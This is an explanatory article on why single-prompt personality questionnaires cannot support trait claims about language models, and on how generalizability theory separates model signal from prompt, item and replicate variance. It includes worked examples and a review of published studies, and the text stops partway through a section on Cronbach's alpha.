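# Separating Trait Signal from Prompt Noise in Language Models: Variance Decomposition and Multi-Prompt Evaluation

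## Trait claims about language models and why one prompt cannot support them

Researchers often describe large language models in terms of personality, for example by calling a model "agreeable" or reporting that it scores high on narcissism. Such trait claims attribute a lasting disposition of some strength to a model or to a persona (a character that the prompt tells the model to play). The evidence usually comes from a psychological questionnaire written for people, but the score depends partly on the model and partly on how the researcher worded, formatted and ordered the questions. Psychologists faced the same problem with human test-takers, and their main tool for it is generalizability theory, a method of splitting the variation in scores among its sources.

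Attributing a trait means more than reporting a score. *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) collects six characteristics of traits from the psychological literature. A trait is an internal factor that is not directly observable, is relatively stable over time, and is consistent across situations. It also distinguishes one individual from another, influences and predicts behaviour, and fairly summarises that behaviour. Psychologists use the term "construct" for the unobserved quality that a test is meant to measure.

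To claim that a model has a trait is to predict that it will behave similarly in situations that differ only in irrelevant ways. An agreeable model, for example, should rate itself about the same whether the prompt ends in "Answer:" or "Response:". Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, distinguish spurious changes, such as an extra space after a colon, from changes of content, such as a "not" in the statement. Adding "not" should reverse the answer, but a spurious change should not affect it. Some variation is acceptable, since question wording affects people's answers too, but irrelevant changes should move the score little compared with the differences the claim is about, such as the difference between this model and others.

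### How a model gets its score

The Machine Personality Inventory shows the procedure in its simplest form. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2022) built it from public-domain questionnaires in *Evaluating and Inducing Personality in Pre-trained Language Models*. It covers the Big Five, the standard set of human personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Each item is a single statement, such as "You love to help others." The model must rate how accurately the statement describes it, choosing from five options that range from "(A). Very Accurate" to "(E). Very Inaccurate".

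For any prompt, the model computes a probability for each possible continuation, and a setting called temperature controls how much chance affects the choice. At temperature 0 the model outputs the most likely continuation; at higher temperatures the same prompt can yield different answers. Responses sampled from one model with exactly the same prompt are called replicates. Jiang and colleagues set the temperature to 0. In *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023) ranked the probabilities that the model assigned to the options instead of sampling responses.

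Next comes scoring. Agreement with "love to help others" indicates agreeableness, so A earns 5 points and E earns 1. Agreement with "know the answers to many questions" counts against it, so the scale runs the other way. A model that picks B for the helping statement and D for the other gets 4 points on each, and its average over the two is 4. For a trait *d* with *N* items, Jiang and colleagues write the score as

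Score(*d*) = (1/*N*) × Σ *f*(LLM(item, template)),

where *f* turns an answer into points and the sum runs over the items of the trait. The template, that is, the instruction and the layout of the options, appears in the formula as a constant. The average smooths out the peculiarities of single items and does nothing about those of the template.

At every step the researcher could have chosen otherwise:

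| Step | Choice in the Machine Personality Inventory | What could have been different |
|---|---|---|
| Item | 120 short statements | The 1,000-item version, or statements from another questionnaire |
| Instruction | How accurately the statement describes the model | Degree of agreement or of likeness; the statement after the options; another language |
| Options | Five, with letters, "Very Accurate" first | Numbers for letters; reverse order; four options with no midpoint |
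| Response | One, at temperature 0 | Several replicates at a higher temperature; free text; option probabilities |
| Scoring | Letters become 1 to 5 points | Other rules for refusals and for replies outside the format |
| Average | Over items, with one template | Over items, templates and replicates |

The scoring row matters because models do not always pick an option. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models*, had to write rules for replies that didn't, including one that counted a reply that only repeated the statement as agreement.

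A prompt variant is a version of an item's wording and format that leaves the item's meaning unchanged. People can sometimes disagree about whether two versions mean the same thing, and some of the disputes below are about this.

### Variance, and how it adds up

Variance is the usual measure of how much the numbers in a set differ. It is the average of their squared distances from the mean. Suppose we give two models an agreeableness test, using the same three prompt variants for each. Model A scores 3, 4 and 5, and model B scores 2, 3 and 4.

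Model A's mean is 4. Its scores lie 1, 0 and 1 away from that mean, so its variance is the average of the squared distances, 0.67. Model B has the same variance around its mean of 3, so the variance within models is 0.67. The two means each lie 0.5 from the overall mean of 3.5, so the variance between models is 0.5 squared, or 0.25. The squared distances of all six scores from 3.5 add up to 5.5, so the total variance is 5.5 divided by 6, or 0.92, which equals the sum of the within-model and between-model variances.

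The match is no accident. A score's distance from the overall mean equals its distance from its own model's mean plus that mean's distance from the overall mean. Squaring this sum gives two squares and a product, and within each model the products cancel, because distances from a mean add up to zero. In symbols, with *Y* for the score and *X* for the model,

Var(*Y*) = E[Var(*Y* | *X*)] + Var(E[*Y* | *X*]).

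The first term on the right is the average variance within models, and the second is the variance of the models' means. The decomposition uses variances because standard deviations, their square roots, do not add in this way. Here the two standard deviations are 0.82 and 0.5, while the total is 0.96.

In the example, differences between the models make up 27% of the total. A researcher who happened to test A with its lowest-scoring prompt and B with its highest would report 3 for A and 4 for B, and wrongly call B the more agreeable model. Giving both models the same prompt would rank them correctly here, but only because the prompts happen to shift both models equally, and A's score could still be anywhere from 3 to 5. The researcher couldn't detect these problems from the data, because estimating the effect of prompts requires more than one prompt. Collecting a hundred responses to the same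 prompt would show how much scores vary by chance in sampling, but all of them would include the same prompt effect.

### Reading off a personality, 2022 to 2024

Much of the early literature bases trait claims on a single prompt. Karra, Nguyen and Tulabandhula, in *Estimating the Personality of White-Box Language Models* (2022), ran a Big Five questionnaire 30 times on models such as GPT-2 and concluded that each had its own "inherent personality traits". Miotto, Rossberg and Kleinberg, in *Who is GPT-3?* (2022), gave GPT-3 a 60-item inventory with six dimensions and collected 100 responses per item at each of ten temperatures above zero. On honesty-humility the model averaged 3.75, with a standard deviation of 0.17, compared with an average of 3.76 in a sample of men from the general population. All the responses came from one wording of the instructions, so the standard deviation mostly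 measures random variation between samples.

Jiang and colleagues asked whether a model has a personality to measure. They used internal consistency as their criterion. If a model has a stable trait, it should answer all items on that trait in a similar direction, so the standard deviation of its item scores should be similar to that of people, which they took from 619,150 human responses. They concluded that GPT-3.5 and Alpaca, a small open model, reach the human level and that models with this kind of training "do exhibit personalities". Alpaca's figures support this conclusion, but those for GPT-3.5 hardly do, since its standard deviations range from 1.22 to 1.76, against about 1 for people. The criterion also measures consistency between items under one fixed template, so a model could meet it and still score quite differently under another template.

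Li and colleagues took more care than most. They gave five models the Short Dark Triad, a 27-statement test of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, and presented the five answer options in every possible order, with three samples per order, for a total of 360 responses per statement. GPT-3.5 scored 3.26 on Machiavellianism against a human average of 2.96, and they interpret such gaps as dark personality patterns. Option order is unlikely to explain the result, but wording might, because the instruction itself stayed the same throughout. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also received an extra opening sentence telling them that they were taking a test and must answer, so a difference between GPT-3 and GPT-4 is partly due to the different prompts.

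The clearest exception to single-prompt testing is the study by Serapio-García and colleagues, published in revised form in a journal in 2025. They built 1,250 combinations of short biographies, item instructions and option formats. They found the personality test scores reliable and valid for some models under some prompting configurations, more so for larger models and those trained to follow instructions. However, the biographies deliberately vary the persona, which is not an irrelevant change when the claim is about a trait of the model itself.

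### The first critics

In *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023), Song, Gupta and colleagues proposed reversing the order of the answer options to see whether the score stays the same. A few months later, in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023), Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli tested the practice of relying on a single prompt. They took three prompts from three earlier studies, including Jiang's and Miotto's templates, and adapted each to a five-point scale. One prompt labels the options with letters, another labels them with numbers, and the third asks only for a number from 1 to 5. ChatGPT and three sizes of Llama 2, Meta's open model, answered 300 items, 60 per trait, at a temperature close to zero.

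ChatGPT scored 4.48 on openness with the first prompt, 3.32 with the second and 2.57 with the third. The first score would suggest a strikingly open model, but the last is below the midpoint. Gupta and colleagues also ran 30 significance tests per model, each comparing the distributions of scores on one trait under two prompts. The difference was significant in 29 of the 30 tests for ChatGPT, and in 19, 26 and 24 for the Llama models from largest to smallest. Half of the tests compared the original prompts with one another and half compared the reversed versions, so the counts reflect wording and format more than option order.

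A significance test can show that a difference is unlikely to be zero, but not how large it is relative to other differences. Variance decomposition can measure this. For ChatGPT's fifteen averages (five traits under three prompts), about 94% of the variance is between prompts and 6% is between traits under the same prompt. Some of the between-prompt variance may come from the scoring. The third prompt reverses the scale so that 1 means "agree", and openness moved from 2.57 to 3.60, nearly its mirror image around 3. This would happen if the answers stayed the same and the scoring did not account for the reversed scale. Reversing the third prompt's scores in the calculation still leaves about 86% of the variance between prompts.

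Gupta and colleagues argue that nobody can show that one of the three prompts is the right one, because a self-assessment item has no correct answer. They add that three research groups had each thought their own prompt good enough to publish with. This is a good reply to defenders of the early studies who object that the prompts ask slightly different things: one asks how accurate a statement is, and another asks whether a described person is "like me".

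The same problem appeared in studies of models' political views. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann et al., 2024) reviewed 12 studies that had given models the Political Compass Test, which has 62 propositions and four answer options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. Ten of the 12 studies used prompts that force a choice, and only three tested robustness beyond repeating the same prompt. The paper also tested ten models at temperature 0, first without forcing a choice. Even the most compliant model then gave a usable answer to only 75.8% of the propositions, and four models gave none.

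They then forced the two models that complied best to choose an answer, using ten slightly different wordings of the opening question. Asking GPT-3.5 to "state" its opinion instead of asking how it "perceives" a proposition moved it from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4) on the economic and social axes, a larger shift than the distance the test's website put between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Across the paraphrases, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 propositions, and Mistral 7B, a small open model, did so on 14. Both models stayed in the left-libertarian quadrant under every wording, so the results support a claim about their quadrant but not about their precise position within it.

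Changing the format had a larger effect than changing a word. When the prompt asked for a blog post or an opinion piece, GPT-3.5 mostly disagreed with 19 propositions that it had mostly agreed with in the multiple-choice version, and Mistral did the same with 23. No proposition moved the other way. Röttger and colleagues advise researchers to make local claims about a particular setting instead of global claims about the model.

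Huang and colleagues, by contrast, judged GPT-3.5-Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, to be consistent. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Psychological Scales on Large Language Models* (2023), they collected 2,500 sets of Big Five scores from it under varied instructions, option labels, option orders and languages, and judged the scores less variable than those of a crowd of people. Both this finding and that of Gupta and colleagues can hold, because Gupta's group tested whether scores differ at all between prompts, while Huang's tested whether they vary more than scores do between people. Models also differ greatly in how stable their answers are. When Shu and colleagues replaced "Answer:" with "Response:", GPT-4 kept 95% of its yes-or-no answers, while the basic 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 kept 17%.

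The models in these experiments are old, and their results are weak evidence about current systems. But the argument about design does not depend on the model, and the practice has continued. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) still relies on the forced-choice Political Compass, arguing that models lean the same way across different political tests. At the other extreme, Zierahn and colleagues conclude that models fully meet none of the six characteristics of a trait. Neither a single score nor a list of contradictions is enough to decide between these positions. That requires knowing how much of the variance in a model's scores is due to the trait, and how many items, prompt variants and replicates are enough to show it.

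## Splitting response variance with generalizability theory

The oldest way to estimate how much of the variance in test scores is signal is classical test theory, which began with work by Charles Spearman in 1904. It treats an observed score *X* as the sum of a true score *T* and an error *E*:

*X* = *T* + *E*.

The true score is the average that a person would get over infinitely many independent administrations of the same test. If errors are unrelated to true scores, the two variances add up, and the reliability of the test is the share that comes from true scores:

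reliability = Var(*T*) / (Var(*T*) + Var(*E*)).

Psychologists cannot observe *T*, so they estimate reliability indirectly. They may give the same test twice, check whether people answer its items consistently, or correlate scores on two parallel forms of the test, which must have the same true scores and equally large errors.

The weakness of the theory is its single error term. A psychologist who repeats a test after a month counts changes between the two occasions as error, while one who compares the two halves of a test taken once counts differences between items. They will usually get different reliabilities for the same test, and the equation gives no way to relate them. The problem is worse with language models because the wording is part of what defines "the same test", so any effect it has ends up in the true score.

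Cronbach, Rajaratnam and Gleser (1963) reinterpreted reliability as how well a researcher can generalize from a score to the universe of observations it comes from. They did not require the observations to be equivalent, as parallel forms must be. If the researcher samples the observation at random, the intraclass correlation (the share of variance that lies between persons) gives an approximate lower bound for their coefficient of generalizability. Dropping the equivalence requirement suits prompts well, since three wordings by three research teams are unlikely to be equivalent.

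In a companion paper, Gleser, Cronbach and Rajaratnam (1965) defined a person's "universe" score as the mean over all these potential observations, and called it "the ideal basis for interpretations or decisions". The universe score replaces the single true score that classical theory gives a person on a test. A person has a different universe score for each universe that a researcher might want to generalize to.

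The technique for splitting the error came from analysis of variance, a statistical method for dividing variation among the factors of an experiment. *Generalizability theory and example* traces generalizability theory to both this method and classical test theory. The funding ended in 1963, Rajaratnam died soon afterwards, and systematic work resumed only in late 1965, though Cronbach and Gleser meanwhile helped other researchers apply the theory. The full account appeared in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (Cronbach, Gleser and colleagues, 1972). Brennan and Liao (2020) note in *Generalizability Theory References* that most researchers date the theory from this book, although it reports work done mainly in the 1960s. In *Generalizability Theory*, a review of the theory's first years of use, Shavelson and Webb (1981) describe it as a theory of the "multifaceted errors" of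 a measurement.

### Facets, crossing and nesting

A facet is a condition of measurement that could have been different, such as the item or the prompt variant. The object of measurement is what the scores are meant to distinguish. Psychologists usually want to distinguish people, so textbooks write *p* for person where the formulas below use *m* for model.

Two facets are crossed if every condition of one occurs with every condition of the other. If five models answer the same 10 items under the same 4 prompt variants, then models, items and variants are all crossed, and the design has 200 combinations, or cells. A facet is nested in another if each of its conditions occurs with only one condition of the other. Replicates are nested in cells, because one model's third response to a prompt does not correspond to another model's third response.

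Prompt variants can also be nested within models, with each model getting its own wording. The researcher then cannot tell whether a model scores higher because it is more agreeable or because its wording raises scores. This problem partly affected Li and colleagues' comparison of GPT-3 with GPT-4.

Crossing also reveals interactions, which the simpler split into variance between and within models hides. In the earlier example, model A scored 3, 4 and 5 under the three prompt variants and model B scored 2, 3 and 4. Suppose B's scores were instead 4, 3 and 2. The variances within and between models would stay the same. But every variant would now average 3.5, and the variance within models would be all interaction, because each rewording that raises A's score lowers B's. Under the first variant, B would even appear more agreeable than A.

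A facet is random if the researcher treats its conditions as a sample from a larger set and wants to generalize to that set, and fixed if the claim concerns only the conditions studied.

Researchers apply the theory in two steps. A generalizability study, or G study, estimates the variance components from data, preferably in a crossed design with several conditions of each facet. A decision study, or D study, uses those components to predict how precise an average score would be in another design, such as one with twice as many items. The G study is defined over the universe of admissible observations, which contains every condition the researcher would accept as a way of taking the measurement. The D study is defined over the universe of generalization, which contains the conditions a particular conclusion is meant to cover and can be narrower.

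### A model for one response

Let *Y* be the score of one response, after reversing the scale for items that count against the trait. For model *m*, prompt variant *v*, item *i* and replicate *r*, generalizability theory writes

*Y* = μ + *m* + *v* + *i* + *mv* + *mi* + *vi* + *mvi* + *r*.

Here μ is the overall average, and every other term is a deviation that averages zero. Two or three letters together denote a single interaction effect, not a product. An interaction is what remains of a cell's average after subtracting the overall average and all simpler effects. In the example with the reversed scores, A's 5 under the third variant is the sum of the overall average of 3.5, a model effect of 0.5, a variant effect of 0 and an interaction of 1. Replicates have no interactions because they are nested in cells.

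The theory assumes that the effects are uncorrelated, so the variance of a single response is the sum of eight components:

σ²(*Y*) = σ²(*m*) + σ²(*v*) + σ²(*i*) + σ²(*mv*) + σ²(*mi*) + σ²(*vi*) + σ²(*mvi*) + σ²(*r*).

The model component σ²(*m*) is the variance of the universe scores, which is the signal. It is large if models' average scores over all wordings and items differ widely.

The variant component σ²(*v*) reflects wordings that raise or lower every model's score equally. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter that applies the theory to AI evaluation, describes the same pattern among judges, where one awards 4s and 5s and another awards 2s and 3s, yet both may rank the models identically. The item component σ²(*i*) reflects items that shift every model's score in the same way. For example, most models may agree more readily that they love to help others than that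 they trust others.

A model × variant interaction occurs when a rewording changes one model's scores but not another's, or changes them in opposite directions. For example, Shu and colleagues' switch from "Answer:" to "Response:" affected the basic Llama 2 model far more than GPT-4. Such changes add to σ²(*mv*) if they shift a model's scores in one direction. If they raise scores on some items and lower them on others, the average over items hardly changes, and they add mostly to σ²(*mvi*), the component for a model that answers a particular item unusually under a particular wording.

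A model × item interaction means that models have different profiles across items. One model might score high on helping and low on trusting, while another with the same average does the reverse. For ability tests, the AIMS chapter gives the example of a model that has memorized one question. A variant × item interaction means that a prompt's wording affects particular items for all models. An instruction to rate agreement might make negatively phrased statements harder for every model to answer correctly but leave positive ones unaffected.

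The replicate component σ²(*r*) is the chance variation between replicates, which is close to zero at temperature 0. With a single response per cell, no calculation can separate it from σ²(*mvi*), which is the statistical reason Stanford AIMS Lab gives for collecting replicates. Researchers who don't need to separate the two can estimate their sum.

The analysis above treats the answer options as equally spaced numbers, so moving from 1 to 2 counts as much as moving from 4 to 5. The AIMS chapter considers this usually defensible for scales with at least five roughly evenly spaced options. The alternative is to model a hidden continuous quantity with thresholds between the options. This takes more work, but it avoids counting a habit of using the top of the scale as a difference in the quality being measured.

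### Relative and absolute error

A study normally reports each model's average over *n*ᵥ variants, *n*ᵢ items and *n*ᵣ replicates per cell. Averaging *n* independent draws divides their variance by *n*, so the divisor for each variance component is the number of separate draws of its effect in the average. A model × variant effect has one draw per variant, so the divisor for σ²(*mv*) is *n*ᵥ, no matter how many items and replicates each variant has. Replicate noise has a new draw in every response, so its divisor is the total number of responses.

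Absolute error is the distance between a model's observed average and its universe score. Every effect except the model's own contributes to it. Relative error is the corresponding error in a model's position compared with other models. If all models answered the same items under the same variants, the effects *v*, *i* and *vi* are identical for all of them and cancel out of every comparison. Subtracting B's average from A's leaves the difference in their universe scores plus differences in *mv*, *mi*, *mvi* and *r*. The variance of the relative error is therefore

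σ²(δ) = σ²(*mv*)/*n*ᵥ + σ²(*mi*)/*n*ᵢ + σ²(*mvi*)/(*n*ᵥ*n*ᵢ) + σ²(*r*)/(*n*ᵥ*n*ᵢ*n*ᵣ),

and that of the absolute error is

σ²(Δ) = σ²(δ) + σ²(*v*)/*n*ᵥ + σ²(*i*)/*n*ᵢ + σ²(*vi*)/(*n*ᵥ*n*ᵢ).

Each has its own coefficient, which runs from 0 to 1. The generalizability coefficient is

G = σ²(*m*) / (σ²(*m*) + σ²(δ)),

and the dependability coefficient is

Phi = σ²(*m*) / (σ²(*m*) + σ²(Δ)).

Phi can never exceed G, because absolute error includes everything in relative error. G is the right coefficient for claims about ranking, such as "Model A is more agreeable than model B", while claims about level, such as "Model A is highly agreeable", need Phi. Comparisons with human norms, such as the one Miotto and colleagues made for GPT-3, also need Phi, because a wording that raised all models' scores by half a point would change the result.

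The AIMS chapter uses "generalizability coefficient" in two ways. It defines G as above when it discusses designs, but earlier it uses the term for the model's share of the total variance of a single response. That share counts differences in item difficulty as error, so it corresponds to Phi for a one-item test.

### An illustrative example

The variance components in the following table are invented for illustration, but their sizes are plausible for averages on a scale from 1 to 5. The last two columns apply the formulas to a common study design, with 1 prompt variant, 10 items and 8 replicates of each item.

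| Source | Variance in a single response | Divisor | Contribution to error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model (*m*) | 0.10 | none | none (signal) |
| Variant (*v*) | 0.02 | 1 | 0.0200, absolute only |
| Item (*i*) | 0.15 | 10 | 0.0150, absolute only |
| Model × variant (*mv*) | 0.06 | 1 | 0.0600 |
| Model × item (*mi*) | 0.10 | 10 | 0.0100 |
| Variant × item (*vi*) | 0.03 | 10 | 0.0030, absolute only |
| Model × variant × item (*mvi*) | 0.12 | 10 | 0.0120 |
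| Replicate (*r*) | 0.20 | 80 | 0.0025 |

The components add up to 0.78, so differences between models make up about 13% of the variance of a single response. Averaging improves on this. The relative error variance of the study is

0.0600 + 0.0100 + 0.0120 + 0.0025 = 0.0845,

and G is 0.10 / 0.1845, or 0.54. The three remaining terms add 0.0380, which brings the absolute error variance to 0.1225 and Phi to 0.10 / 0.2225, or 0.45.

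Taking square roots converts these variances to points on the scale. The models' universe scores have a standard deviation of 0.32 and the absolute error has one of 0.35, so the typical error is slightly larger than the typical difference between a model and the average. If a model scores 3.8, its universe score could plausibly lie anywhere from 3.1 to 4.5. Rankings are a little more reliable. If the effects are normally distributed, two models drawn at random would be ranked in the right order about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

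The model × variant interaction accounts for 71% of the relative error, even though it is one of the smaller components in a single response. The replicate component is the largest in a single response but contributes the least to the error. Although replicates are the easiest data to collect, going from 8 to 800 of them would only raise G from 0.54 to 0.55.

If variants were nested within models, with each model getting its own randomly chosen variant, *v* and *vi* would no longer cancel out of the comparisons. With the same variance components, the relative error variance would rise to 0.1075, and G would fall to 0.48.

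Stanford AIMS Lab reports a simulation in which prompts look much less harmful. On a long, fixed benchmark, the effects of changing prompts and items largely cancelled across models, and disagreement between raters was the dominant source of error that a researcher could fix. But the simulation treats a change of prompt as a change in item difficulty that is the same for every model. In the notation used here, prompts act only through *v* and *vi*, which cancel in any comparison between models that saw the same prompts. Real prompts would be as harmless only if σ²(*mv*) and σ²(*mvi*) were close to zero. The chapter itself warns that one model may beat another with one template and lose to it with the next.

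### Are prompts random or fixed?

The calculation so far treats the single prompt variant as a random draw from the many the researcher could have used. If the claim is only about this variant, the prompt is a fixed condition, and each model's reaction to it becomes part of what the study measures. The model × variant component then moves from the error variance to the universe-score variance, which rises from 0.10 to 0.16. The relative error variance falls to 0.0245, and G rises from 0.54 to 0.87.

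The same can be done with items. The four values of G below all come from the same data, in which the total variance between the models' averages is 0.1845.

| What the claim generalizes over | Universe-score variance | Relative error variance | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| New replicates only | 0.1820 | 0.0025 | 0.99 |
| New replicates and new items | 0.1600 | 0.0245 | 0.87 |
| New replicates and new prompt variants | 0.1100 | 0.0745 | 0.60 |
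| New replicates, items and prompt variants | 0.1000 | 0.0845 | 0.54 |

The first row is the reliability a researcher gets by repeating the whole test with an identical prompt. It is almost perfect, but it provides very little evidence about a trait. Each of the four values is correct for a different question, which is how generalizability theory reconciles the conflicting reliabilities of classical theory. A study with a single prompt can estimate only the first two. It cannot separate σ²(*mv*) from σ²(*m*), so it will estimate the signal as 0.16 even if the researcher wants to make a claim about the model in general.

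Psychologists who study language have argued about an equivalent choice since the 1960s. They usually test a sample of people on a sample of words, and for a long time they treated the people as random and the words as fixed. Westfall, Nichols and Yarkoni illustrate the issue in *Fixing the stimulus-as-fixed-effect fallacy in task fMRI* with two possible titles for a brain-imaging paper. In one, a brain region responds more strongly to "chair", "house" and "tree" than to "run", "pay" and "speak", and in the other, it responds more strongly to nouns than to verbs. An analysis that treats the six words as fixed supports only the first title, though almost any researcher would prefer the second. The paper also quotes the psycholinguist Edmund Coleman, who wrote in 1964 that many studies of verbal behaviour "have little scientific point" if their conclusions apply only to the language materials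 used.

Herbert Clark made the problem famous in 1973 under the name "the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy". The usual practice was to average over words and test whether an effect held across people, with a statistic called *F*₁. Some researchers also averaged over people and tested whether it held across words, with *F*₂. Even when both tests succeed separately, they do not show that the effect would hold for new people and new words at the same time. Clark recommended a combined statistic that takes both sources of variation into account, with a lower bound that anyone can compute from the two:

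min *F*′ = *F*₁*F*₂ / (*F*₁ + *F*₂).

The choice of test can change the conclusion. In an experiment presented in Schuurman's (2011) lecture slides, the effect of repetition type was significant by *F*₁ and marginally significant by *F*₂, but not significant by min *F*′ (*p* = 0.195).

Forster and Dickinson, in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* (1976), simulated experiments in which no effect existed and counted how often each test found one. In extreme cases *F*₁ and *F*₂ produced at least ten times as many false positives as they should. At a nominal rate of 5%, that would mean a false positive in at least half of all experiments.

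The illustrative components produce errors of this size without extreme assumptions. Suppose two models have the same universe score, and we compare their averages from 1 variant, 10 items and 8 replicates using a significance test at the 5% level. If we count only replicate noise as error, the estimated standard deviation of the difference between the averages is 0.07, but the actual standard deviation is 0.41. With normally distributed effects, the test will then find a significant difference between the two equal models about 74% of the time. Treating the items as random reduces this to about 29%. The remaining excess over 5% comes from treating the prompt as fixed.

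Some researchers dispute that language materials should always be treated as random. Schuurman summarizes the objections of Jeroen Raaijmakers, who pointed out that Clark's argument assumes random and independent sampling of items within each condition. In practice, experimenters often match the words in their conditions or counterbalance them so that each word appears in every condition. Raaijmakers concluded that *F*₁ is enough if they do this carefully. Forster and Dickinson's simulations also give the critics some support, because min *F*′ was very conservative when items varied little and would then miss real effects. *The stimuli-as-fixed-effect fallacy*, a blog post on the debate, agrees that treating stimuli as fixed is not always a mistake, but denies that psycholinguists have generally analysed their data correctly.

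Matching models by giving them all the same prompts and items removes *v*, *i* and *vi* from comparisons between models. In the example, this removes 0.0380 of the 0.1225 absolute error variance. But it doesn't remove the model × variant interaction, because two models can respond differently to the same prompt. Estimating variance components also avoids the excessive conservatism of min *F*′. A researcher who has used several prompts can estimate σ²(*mv*), and if it is near zero, treating prompts as random hardly lowers G.

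Tal Yarkoni extended the argument to psychology as a whole. In *The generalizability crisis*, he observes that psychologists routinely model participants as random effects but rarely do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, even when they clearly intend to generalize over them. This omission can greatly inflate false positives. More broadly, he argues that researchers draw sweeping verbal conclusions that have no meaningful connection to the quantities they estimated. Much of the early work on the personality of language models has the same problem.

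Lakens and colleagues reject Yarkoni's diagnosis in *There is no generalizability crisis* (2022). They argue that psychology already has two established ways of evaluating generalizability: trying to falsify a theory's predictions and collecting confirming evidence. They call Yarkoni's alternative "neo-operationalism" and say that it cannot work for the hypothetical concepts psychologists use, because nobody can define the universe of operationalizations (all the ways to turn a concept such as agreeableness into a measurement) and because a concept does not reduce to its operationalizations.

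Their point about the universe is convincing if the universe is every possible measure of agreeableness, including conversations and tasks that nobody has invented yet. It is much weaker for rewordings of a prompt, because a researcher can define a universe of prompts by describing how they are produced, such as from a template with interchangeable instructions and option labels. The results then apply to prompts of that kind, and a critic who finds the universe too narrow can say which prompts are missing. Hand-picked prompts are not a random sample from any universe, so treating them as random means judging that others like them would give similar results.

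The point about concepts is correct, and generalizability theory does not address it. A universe score is an average of responses, so if a model tends to agree with any statement under every wording, this tendency becomes part of its universe score and can raise G. Variance components are still needed, though. A falsificationist could test the claim that a model is agreeable by predicting that it will also score high under a new wording. To know whether a drop of 0.3 points refutes the claim, one needs to know how much scores normally vary between wordings, which σ²(*v*) and σ²(*mv*) measure.

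Whether to treat prompts as random therefore depends on the claim the researcher wants to make. A company that runs a chatbot with one unchanging system prompt may only care how models behave under that prompt, and can treat it as fixed. So can a developer who compares successive versions of a model under a standard template and reports the result as a change under that template. But if the claim is that a model is agreeable, without reference to a template, the prompt is random, and the coefficient in the example is 0.54 for a ranking and 0.45 for a level.

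## What is being measured: a model, a persona or a single score

Scores in a table differ in several ways, and the researcher has to decide which differences to treat as signal. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, points out that the objects of measurement need not be persons. With language models, they can be models or personas that one model plays. A researcher may also only want to know where a single model stands on the scale.

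Suppose a prompt opens with a short biography, such as "I am a vegan. I love country music." In a study that compares models, the biography is one of many possible openings, so its effect on the scores is noise, but in a study that compares personas, that effect is what the researcher wants to measure.

### Differences among models

In the formulas for G and Phi, the objects of measurement were models. This fits the definition of a trait as something that distinguishes one individual from another. *Personality Without Persons?* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) asks whether Big Five inventories distinguish one model from another.

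*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) makes the same choice for benchmarks scored by an LLM judge, a language model that rates text written by another model. Two earlier applications of generalizability theory to such benchmarks took the test item as the object of measurement. Their results show how consistently judges distinguish items, which matters for annotation quality, but not whether the benchmark can distinguish systems. In the illustrative components, switching the object from models to items would turn the item variance of 0.15 from error into signal and make the model variance of 0.10 a source of absolute error.

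G also depends on which models the study includes. If the standard deviation of the models' universe scores were halved, σ²(*m*) would fall from 0.10 to 0.025. With the same relative error variance of 0.0845, G would drop from 0.54 to 0.23, although the study would measure each model just as precisely. A researcher could raise G by adding a model trained to be rude. In a comparison limited to ten current frontier models, Anand found that differences between systems made up only 1.9% to 4.2% of the total variance on three of four item sets.

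For a claim about two particular models, the minimum detectable difference avoids this problem. It is the smallest gap between two observed averages that would be significant at the 5% level:

MDD = 1.96 × √(2σ²(δ)).

The formula contains no σ²(*m*), so its result does not change when the researcher adds or removes other models. For the illustrative study with 1 variant, 10 items and 8 replicates, it gives 0.81 points on a five-point scale, so noise alone could easily produce a reported difference of half a point.

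Anand calculated this quantity for quality ratings on a scale from 0 to 5. With thirty items, one judge and one run, it ranged from 0.58 to 1.24 points, while the median of 60 improvements claimed in published papers was 0.28. The panel of nine judges deliberately included a weak one, so these thresholds are probably too high for a study with good judges. Still, the example shows why a difference between models needs an error estimate.

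### Building respondents from prompts

Serapio-García and colleagues wanted to know whether personality questionnaires work for language models as they do for people. The usual analyses need many respondents, so they created 1,250 simulated respondents for each model by combining different prompt parts:

| Part of the prompt | Example or description | Versions |
|---|---|---|
| Persona instruction | A request to respond in a way that matches the description | 1 |
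| Biographic description | "I like to garden. I like photography. I love traveling." | 50 |
| Item instruction | "Thinking about the statement," | 5 |
| Item | "I value cooperation over competition" | 419 |
| Item postamble | A request to rate agreement or accuracy, with the answer options | 5 for each questionnaire |

The 50 biographies, 5 instructions and 5 postambles give 1,250 combinations, or response profiles. Each model answered all 419 items under every combination, for 523,750 responses per model. The items came from two Big Five inventories, of 300 and 44 items, and 11 scales of related qualities such as aggression and creativity. The study covered 18 models, from small open ones to GPT-4o.

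The biographies came from a dataset of dialogues. Most mention hobbies, jobs and family, although a few describe traits directly, for example "I'm usually very shy". The researchers presented every item in a separate prompt. According to St John's College, Cambridge's *‘Personality test’ shows AI chatbots mimic human traits*, earlier studies skewed their results by giving a model the whole questionnaire at once, so that each answer built on the previous ones. The team also ranked the probabilities of the answer options instead of sampling, which removed random variation. All differences among a model's 1,250 profiles therefore come from the text of the prompts.

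The journal version, in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, has the title *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits in large language models*.

### Cronbach's alpha when the respondents are prompts

To measure reliability, Serapio-García and colleagues used Cronbach's alpha and two related coefficients, and required at least 0.70 on all three. Alpha measures internal consistency, that is, whether respondents who score high on one item of a scale tend to score high on the others. For a scale with *k* items,

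α = *k*/(*k* − 1) × (1 − Σσ²ᵢ / σ²ₓ),

where σ²ᵢ is the variance of item *i* across respondents and σ²ₓ is the variance of their total scores.

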